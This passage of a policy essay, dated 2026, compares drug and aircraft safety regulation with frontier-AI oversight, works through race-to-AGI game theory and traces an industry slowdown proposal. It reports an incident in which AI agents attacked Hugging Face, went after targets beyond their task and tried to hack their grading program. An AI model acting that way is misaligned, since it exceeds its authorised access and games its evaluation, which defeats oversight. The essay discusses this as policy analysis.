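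He also found little evidence that the missing drugs were mostly ineffective. By his estimate, patients lost benefits worth $300 million to $400 million a year, and weaker price competition cost them another $50 million. They saved at most about $75 million by avoiding ineffective drugs. He compared the net effect to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all their drug spending.

Peltzman's method attributes to the law whatever his model cannot explain. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list other possible causes: companies may have used up the easier discoveries, thalidomide may have frightened doctors and manufacturers, and safety testing was becoming more elaborate anyway. To separate these causes from the law's effect, they compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs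 discovered per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and to about a third in Britain. They estimated that the law had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which explained over a third of the total rise. This effect is large, but much smaller than the one Peltzman estimated.

Critics also complained of a "drug lag", meaning that Americans waited longer than Europeans for the same medicines. *FDA Drug Approval* (1980), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found that the FDA took about 20 months on average to approve a drug. Approval was considerably faster in eight of the nine foreign countries that GAO visited, and a drug for epilepsy reached Swiss patients about six years before it reached Americans. Of 14 important drugs, 13 had been on sale in at least one foreign country first, but this is weaker evidence of a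 lag, because even a country of average speed would rarely beat all nine. All nine countries also required proof that drugs were safe and effective, so the FDA could have become faster without abandoning the 1962 standard.

Gieringer, writing in a Cato Institute journal, estimated how many American lives were lost to delays in drug approval. He estimated how much new drugs had reduced death rates and assumed that a delay postponed all of those gains equally. For delays of 8 to 19 months, he calculated a loss of 21,000 to 120,000 lives per decade. He compared this with three foreign drug disasters of the 1960s, including thalidomide, each of which could have killed or disabled about 10,000 Americans. If American rules prevented all three, they may have spared about 30,000 people from death or disability, a number in the lower part of his range.

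Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. Gieringer admitted that his figure for delay might be too high, since doctors rarely used blood-pressure drugs for years after their approval. The larger estimates of deaths from delaying robotaxis also assume rapid adoption. Gieringer thought the United States had escaped the other two disasters largely by luck. But his comparison leaves out dangerous drugs that trials stopped before they went on sale anywhere, and nobody knows how many people those would have harmed.

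### Faster approval that kept the trials

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. By 1997 it was to review priority drugs within six months and others within twelve. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, found that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and attributed about two thirds of the fall to the fees. Approval times had begun to fall before the fees. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995) reports that successful applications submitted in 1987 took 33 months on average, while those submitted in 1992 took 19. By 1994 the median approval time for new compounds was 18 months in the United States and about 30 in Britain, the country that American reformers most often cited as a model.

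The FDA also created accelerated approval in 1992, which lets a company sell a drug based on an indirect measure that predicts a benefit to patients, followed by a trial to confirm the benefit (BioSpace, *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*). In cancer, the lag has reversed. Of the 152 cancer drugs that both the FDA and the EU's regulator approved between 2003 and 2024, the FDA approved 143 first, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *20 Years of FDA Leadership in Novel Cancer Drug Approvals* (2025). But across new drugs generally, Japan was faster than the FDA in a comparison reported by RAPS, with a median approval time of 290 days against 356.

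None of this abolished trials or made approval automatic. By May 1995, the FDA had approved only 56 per cent of the 700 applications that companies submitted between 1987 and 1992. It still approved some dangerous drugs. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because it raised the risk of heart attacks. It is unclear whether a slower review would have caught the problem.

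The FDA relaxed its requirements again in February 2026, when it made one main trial plus confirmatory evidence the default instead of two main trials. Congress had allowed approval on that basis since 1997, according to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*. Former FDA officials said they were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

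Competition with China has also begun to affect drug rules. In June the American health department planned reforms to persuade companies to begin early trials at home instead of overseas (Gardner, 2026, *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research*). The FDA formally launched a pilot in September. China's new five-year plan for its drug industry has since increased the pressure on American policymakers, according to *HHS seeks to speed up clinical trials* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026). These reforms are evidence that rivalry can loosen medical rules, but so far they mainly help companies start testing on people sooner. Companies must still prove that a drug works before they sell it.

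### The 737 MAX

In aviation, competition caused harm within the approval system. Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in 2010. Boeing responded the next year by fitting larger engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft. The engines' size and position affected how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. PlaneFYI's *Boeing 737 MAX* describes how MCAS could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

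Investigators for the House transport committee concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to the failures. They also blamed the FAA for delegating so much certification work to Boeing's own employees, some of whom did not pass on safety concerns. The United States had kept its certification rules but left much of the checking to a company under commercial pressure.

No country grounded the MAX after the first crash. The day after the second crash, China ordered its airlines to ground all 96 of theirs, according to Fortune (2019). Britain, Australia and the EU soon followed. Meanwhile, the FAA repeated that it saw no safety problem, and Boeing's chief executive defended the plane in a call with President Trump. Trump announced an American grounding on 13 March, when the United States was the last place still flying the MAX, Aviation Today (2019) reported.

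China's decision was costly because its airlines flew more of these planes than any other country's. But China was also developing a competing airliner, and Goh reported for Reuters that Chinese state media boasted of having acted first. Europe also had a competing manufacturer, Airbus. Because caution hurt a foreign competitor in both cases, the speed of the response alone does not show whether safety or competition mattered more.

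The American decision is therefore the better test. Boeing was the country's largest exporter, and The Points Guy suggests that its influence made a grounding harder. Senators and passengers pressed for one, and many passengers said they would not fly on the plane. The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months while Airbus kept selling its competing plane. Competition probably delayed the American grounding by only a couple of days, but it did far more harm while Boeing was designing and certifying the plane.

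### Why caution was possible

Several features of drugs and aircraft helped regulators hold these products back. Robotaxis share most of these features, medical AI shares some, and frontier AI shares few.

| | Medical AI | Robotaxis | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can see the harm and trace its cause | Often only with a comparison group | Yes, for crashes and breakdowns | Sometimes, but the worst harm could come without warning |
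| Regulators can identify the product and withdraw it | Yes for device software, less so for general chatbots | Yes | Only while the developer controls every copy |
| Regulators control access to the market | Yes for devices, with exemptions | Yes, through permits | They could control sales, but foreign use would remain |
| Buyers demand safety | Hospitals do, but find it hard to judge | Passengers do | Buyers want reliability, but others may bear the gravest risks |
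| Countries accept one another's approvals | In part | They are developing common rules | No established system |

When countries accept each other's approvals, exporters have a reason to want a strict regulator at home. Other countries had long relied on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft, so its certificate gave manufacturers access to foreign markets. Fortune noted that Britain and Australia broke with that convention when they ignored the FAA's advice in 2019. The FDA also works with 13 partners in a project that speeds up reviews of cancer drugs across countries. A regulator that lowers its standards to help domestic companies may lose the trust that helps them sell abroad.

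Most importantly, a country could protect its own people without waiting for others to act. China's grounding of the 737 MAX made Chinese passengers safer while the plane was still flying in America, just as a city that suspends a dangerous robotaxi makes its own streets safer. Banning a dangerous frontier model would protect a country much less, because someone abroad could still use the model to attack that country's computer networks or help make a biological weapon.

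The military stakes also differ, because a country that approved drugs slowly did not have to fear that a faster one would conquer it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a nation three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. If he is even partly right, the record of drug and aircraft rules is weak evidence that rival states would accept a slowdown in frontier AI.

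### Testing frontier models like aircraft

In the same 2026 essay, Amodei nevertheless proposes modelling American AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a set level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or deter a model's deployment if the tests revealed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

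These rules would cover the company Amodei runs but could also burden its competitors, so his support isn't enough to show that they are well designed. The rules would at least give regulators a defined product to examine and the power to keep it off the American market.

One objection is that an airliner endangers passengers only once it flies, whereas a frontier model can do harm before release, if it is stolen or used inside the company. Amodei's security rules address theft, but the power to block a model covers only its deployment, so a company whose model failed the test could still use it to develop a better one. The proposal therefore would not by itself amount to a slowdown, though companies would have less reason to build models they could not sell.

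It is also unclear what tests a model should have to pass. Aircraft inspectors can draw on decades of crash investigations, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems escaping human control. Amodei writes that fixed requirements in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy could take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort while mattering very little, and could miss some of the largest risks. For this reason, he previously favoured laws that only required companies to disclose their tests and safety procedures. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, citing the threat to cybersecurity from his company's Mythos Preview model.

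The 737 MAX shows the risk of letting a company's employees judge its own product. Amodei would allow either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects to test AI systems. Outside testers would be more independent than Boeing's employees were. But if developers could choose and pay their own testers, lenient testers would win more business, so the government would do better to assign testers to developers.

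Slow testing would also be a problem for frontier AI models, which may be obsolete within a year. Even for drugs, Amodei wants agencies to prepare to replace some testing steps with AI simulation once it works. Tests of a frontier model would have to take weeks or months. That would limit the drawbacks of delay but leave little time to discover harms that are rare or develop slowly, which even drug trials can miss.

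Gieringer's alternative to mandatory drug approval was to warn patients and let them choose their own risks. This does not work for frontier AI, because the victims of a cyberattack would not have agreed to the risk.

Amodei expects the comparison with aircraft to hold only for a while. He writes that the most powerful systems may soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules. Governments control such materials before any company sells them, and they also worry about what other states possess. American testing before release could not address that worry, because states would need to verify each other's holdings.

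## Game theory: when rivals race and when they hold back

How much a country gains by slowing frontier AI depends on what its rivals do. Simple two-by-two games of racing and restraint take the payoffs as given, while more detailed models derive them from the chance of disaster, the size of a rival's lead and the value of winning. These models show what someone has to believe for racing to make sense, but they can't predict what a government will do.

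### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

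A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on "enmity", *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With *n* teams, each wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team with safety level *s* cuts it by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins. The gain and the loss balance when

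*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, that enmity is full, and that the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose complete safety, its rival could overtake it by choosing a safety level below 0.7. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.3, so that the rival would need a level below zero to win. The leader still wins, but with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. It would need a lead of 1 or more to choose complete safety and still be sure of winning.

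With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger, because a leader who sees a close rival has a reason to cut safety. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know one another's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. The teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to one another, so the model cannot represent a team that slows down because it sees its rival slow down.

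### Two states and four outcomes

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses. A state that pauses puts safety first for a time and may still build superintelligence later. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. That number is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of control.

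Four variables determine what the states do:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of losing control, *C*, as a multiple of the value of winning safely;
- uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, which makes a lead less decisive.

Take two equally capable states, a winner who takes everything, and the lower of the two levels of uncertainty in the paper's charts. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If A races while B pauses, A's chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent, and its payoff is

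0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), or about 0.69 − 0.12*C*

This is more than 0.5 as long as *C* is below about 1.6. If B is already racing, pausing cuts A's chance of winning to 18 per cent, so pausing is the better choice only when *C* exceeds about 8.9. Between those values, each state does whatever it expects the other to do.

On the model's capability scale, racing adds 0.15, so a state that leads by 0.2 would stay slightly ahead even if it paused while its rival raced.

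| World | What the states do | Value of *C* with no gap | Value of *C* with a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

With a clear lead, both states pause at a much lower value of *C*, because the leader has less to fear from pausing and the laggard has less hope of winning. Reducing the winner's advantage also lowers the values of *C* at which states pause. If the advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states enter the Trust world at *C* = 0.8 instead of 1.6, and Safe Harmony at 5.9 instead of 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers those limits to 0.8 and 2.2.

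States act on the cost they perceive in losing control, which Roussel and colleagues argue has been rising since 2023. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This is good evidence of concern, but *C* is the cost of losing control relative to the value of winning. If politicians have also come to value winning more, *C* may not have risen.

Pausing may look better than it is because of two assumptions: that a state that pauses and then wins runs no risk of catastrophe, and that the pause delays none of the benefits.

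### Two companies and a moving safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two rival companies that each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a fixed speed *g*. While the more capable company is above that level, there is a constant danger of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*.

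A worked example shows when pacing is worth more than racing. Suppose the companies discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, and both companies' profits grow by 4 per cent a year if both go at full speed. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5). Both companies start exactly on the safety line, and *L* is the yearly risk of disaster above it.

If both pace, their profits grow by 2 per cent a year without risk. If both race, profits grow by 4 per cent, but the companies may lose everything. In multiples of a year's current profit, the two paths are worth

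pacing: 1 / (0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5

racing: 1 / (0.10 − 0.04 + *L*) = 1 / (0.06 + *L*)

Racing and pacing are worth the same when the risk is 2 per cent a year. Racing is worth 14.3 at a risk of 1 per cent, which is more than pacing, and 11.1 at 3 per cent, which is less.

This sum compares only joint payoffs, and in a prisoner's dilemma both sides also prefer joint restraint but cannot keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore test separately whether one company would start racing on its own. If its rival sees the change at once and responds by racing permanently, the company that started gets only the value of a joint race. Above 2 per cent, that is less than the 12.5 it gets from joint pacing, so it has no reason to start. Below 2 per cent, either company can get at least the value of a joint race by racing, whatever its rival does, so the companies cannot sustain permanent pacing.

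The calculation changes for a company whose rival never slows. Suppose that at full speed a company's own progress raises its profits by 10 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 6 per cent, which gives the net 4 per cent. If both companies slow to half speed, each loses 2 percentage points of annual profit growth. A company that slows alone loses 5 points, because its rival's progress still lowers its profits by the full 6 per cent. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is above 5 per cent a year, and only for the company in front, since the more capable company determines the danger.

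| Yearly risk | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing |
| 2% to 5% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 5% | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In general, the lower limit is (1 − *g*) times the net growth in profits, and the upper limit is (1 − *g*) times the growth from a company's own progress. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the limits would fall to 1 and 2.5 per cent. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the companies give up less growth.

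Companies have less reason to hold back if they are already above the safety line, because they would have to stop and wait for safety to catch up while their existing models remained dangerous. In the example, with a risk of 3 per cent, two equally capable companies would accept a wait of up to about 2.6 years. If safety were further behind than that, both would do better to keep racing. This is worrying if today's models are already well beyond what is safe, since companies could delay a slowdown until they no longer had reason to accept it.

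The example's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *L*. The model also assumes safety research moves at the same speed whatever the companies do. Racing might slow that research by drawing staff and computing power away from it, or speed it up by giving researchers better AI models to study.

### Hidden progress

A company can improve a model internally for some time before releasing it. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices and keep some of the benefit after the rival responds.

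In the example with a 3 per cent risk, breaking away and staying hidden for *T* years is worth

16.7 − 5.6 × e<sup>−0.06*T*</sup>

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. This exceeds the value of pacing, 12.5, once *T* passes about 4.8 years. At a risk of 2.5 per cent the limit is 2.2 years, and just above 2 per cent it is close to zero. Above 5 per cent, no amount of delay undermines pacing.

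Companies release new models much more often than every two years, so with these numbers secrecy would matter only when the case for pacing was already weak. But in this version of the model, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release, whereas in practice someone could steal it or its developer could lose control of it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, track it from inside the company.

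This advice is consistent with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the two apply to different situations. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team learns how close its rival is and makes a single choice, whereas here a company learns whether its rival is keeping to the pace and can respond to a breach. Inspections might therefore provide most of the benefit with less of the danger if inspectors confirmed that a company was respecting a limit without publishing how close it was to its competitors.

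Faster detection can still backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model companies that can only stop permanently. If news of a stop travels too slowly, a company that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on, so both may race until disaster strikes. If each company also suspects that its rival might never stop, it may respond to quicker news by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can therefore rule out an early joint stop that was possible before, and even better monitoring can make it possible again.

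### Whether winning is worth as much as racers assume

All these results depend on what the winner gains. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could dominate all the others. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task.

A small lead in AI may not be enough for a state to overpower its rivals. If AI improves in many steps, a state at step 30 might overpower one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Followers can also catch up by copying or stealing the leader's model. In 2025, the leading AI companies were at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means resisting a determined state. A rival that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

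Supporters of racing reply that AI might soon improve itself so quickly that even a short lead would become enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid change would also make the developer more likely to lose control, and a state cannot dominate others with an AI it doesn't control. This is a good reason to expect less from winning, but a state might still gain a large military advantage without being able to dominate everyone.

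Starting with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and changing one payoff at a time shows how each change affects the game. Each number is a state's own payoff, and only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

| Assumption added | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
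| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is a trust dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion by similar reasoning. But doubts about winning matter less to this result than the paper's title implies. In the third row, racing is still at least as good as holding back whatever the rival does. Holding back becomes the better reply to restraint only when the payoff from joint restraint rises from 3 to 5, and that increase assumes that states can cooperate well enough to reduce the dangers. Someone who doubts that they can would accept the payoffs in the third row but not those in the last.

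### Adding a cost of delay

That table also leaves out the cost of waiting. Suppose joint restraint postpones cures and other benefits worth *d* to each state, so that its payoff falls from 5 to 5 − *d*. Suppose too that a state that holds back alone loses nothing extra, because it can import the cures its rival finds. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then better when

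(5 − *d*) × *p* > 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1 / (3 − *d*)

If delay has no cost (*d* = 0), a state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than one third likely to do the same. If *d* is 1, that probability must be more than one half. If *d* is more than 2, a state does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. If *d* is more than 4, both states prefer a joint race to joint restraint.

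A similar change to the model by Roussel and colleagues makes a joint pause harder to sustain. If a state loses a tenth of the value of a safe win by pausing, a joint pause between two equally capable states is stable only if *C* is above 2.4, instead of 1.6. In the example with two companies, which already counts forgone profits, raising net growth from 4 to 6 per cent raises the lower limit on risk from 2 to 3 per cent a year.

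Benefits can also arrive long before the race ends. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), includes these early benefits in its model of a race between two countries. In each round, one country may build AGI. If neither does, both earn a return that depends on the progress so far and on who is accelerating.

For example, suppose that accelerating while others hold back improves a country's chance of being first by an amount worth 20, and that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given round. If accelerating brings no extra return before AGI arrives, restraint is stable when accelerating adds more than 20 in expected harm from shared risk. If accelerating also brings an extra return of 2 in each earlier round, the country can expect nine such rounds, worth 18 in all, so the expected harm has to exceed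 38. Modest benefits along the way can therefore matter almost as much as being first.

The extra return should include only benefits that depend on more capable models, which largely excludes the benefits of robotaxis and mammogram software. Abraham and colleagues combine the gains from developing AI with those from adopting it. They acknowledge that countries might pursue development and adoption separately, which could weaken the incentive to accelerate.

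### More players and domestic politics

Most of these models have two players, although several companies and perhaps more than two states could build frontier AI. Armstrong and colleagues calculate that going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 per cent when there is full enmity and no information about capability. Roussel and colleagues also expect more players to leave less room for a moratorium.

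The usual explanation, set out in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is that each of many players gains the full benefit of breaking ranks but suffers only a small share of the harm. This fits overfishing better than an AI catastrophe, which would hit every player in full however many there were. A more relevant problem is that one company's restraint achieves little if even one of four others might race. Restraint is still possible with more players. *Racing to Ruin* argues that companies will stop at a certain level of danger, and its argument extends to any number of them, provided each sees immediately when another stops.

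Treating a country as a single player is a bigger simplification. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies' choices. In practice, a company may race when its government prefers caution, or hold back when its government wants speed. Roussel and colleagues point out that a party facing an election every four years may put winning ahead of the country's long-term interests.

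Leaders may also have private reasons to hurry. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that an agreement not to build superintelligence can be stable if the chance of doom exceeds 10 per cent, provided doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. One commenter objected that leaders might hope to escape death from old age. If that doubled the value of winning for them, the threshold would rise to 18 per cent.

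Domestic politics can also favour caution, as it seems to have done when China froze robotaxi permits and members of Congress resisted a driverless-car bill. Voters who object to AI lower a government's payoff from racing whether or not its rival slows, but none of these models includes them.

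## The 2026 proposal by AI company heads to slow down

In 2026 the people running the leading AI companies began asking for a slowdown themselves. Earlier calls had come mainly from outside the industry.

### Two earlier calls

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No major company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

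In October 2025 the institute published a shorter and more drastic statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, but did not include the heads of the leading AI companies. Eleven months later, a ban was still only one of several loose proposals in Congress, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

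### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

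Reports of the number of signatures differ because people kept signing. The total was 1,134 on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Two days later it was over 1,200, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and by 2 August it was 1,324, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

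The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. Meta's chief scientist signed, but on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs talked too much about doom.

The employees described a collective action problem in which each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected: "It is their company. They could just stop."

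### Amodei's first essay

Amodei's essay of 12 September went further than the letter, because he wanted the slowdown to begin. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet.

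He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

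Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the call by that evening. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement, but Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that frontier models run on, had already dismissed the risks as overblown.

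### Trump's rejection

Trump replied the next day that whoever wins AI wins, but he left a little room for compromise. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, before blaming "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not materialise (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He was blunter on 14 September, when he called the warnings "a hoax" in a live telephone call with Huang at a conference in Los Angeles.

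Trump also wrote that no industry's leaders had ever asked for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His former AI adviser David Sacks suspected that Amodei wanted rules that would protect Anthropic from newer rivals. Both men opposed the plan, but their objections conflict, because regulation can hardly ruin the leading companies and also protect them from competition.

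The administration's conduct fits poorly with the idea that America must never hold back a model. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for about twenty days because officials feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar reports that the administration had to use export-control law, since no law dealt specifically with AI safety. The government was therefore willing, at least briefly and over a specific danger, to stop the leading American company from selling its best products during a race with China. The slowdown it rejected in September was general and open-ended.

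### Whether antitrust law allows a joint slowdown

Amodei's second step may be illegal without help from Congress. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own, but if four companies agree to improve their products more slowly, their customers get worse products than they would have under competition, which is the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent.

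Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that a group cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition is itself harmful. AI companies would face less legal risk if they agreed on common tests than if they agreed to train less often.

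Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built almost entirely from these public statements. The plaintiffs call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and triple damages. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (AP, 2026) describes the alleged harm to paying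 subscribers.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the companies agreed on anything definite, because publicly agreeing with a proposal does not necessarily create a contract to carry it out. Even so, the lawsuit gives executives a reason to discuss a slowdown less openly, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether they mean what they say.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation while seeking an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' proposed exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. A broad exemption could also cover agreements on prices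 or customers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

Existing law may allow more coordination than either side suggests. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several lawful ways to work together on safety, with varying protection and oversight. A senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about the plans before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). In November, lawyers in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

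Congress could avoid most of this difficulty by setting the pace by law. Companies subject to the same statute would not need to make an agreement or trust one another to keep it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, about two weeks after calling the warnings a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the companies. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

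Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the Accord recommends steps like his embedded evaluators. The Accord therefore moves the industry some way towards the first part of his plan, and even Nvidia has joined. But audits and safety teams do not limit how fast anyone improves a model, so a company could meet both deadlines and train its next system as quickly as before.

The Accord also makes Trump's position more complicated than his remarks suggest. He accepted outside scrutiny, which is only a small disadvantage in a race, but refused the part that could make America lose its lead.

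### The second essay

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He still wanted to slow down, and now he wanted a federal law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
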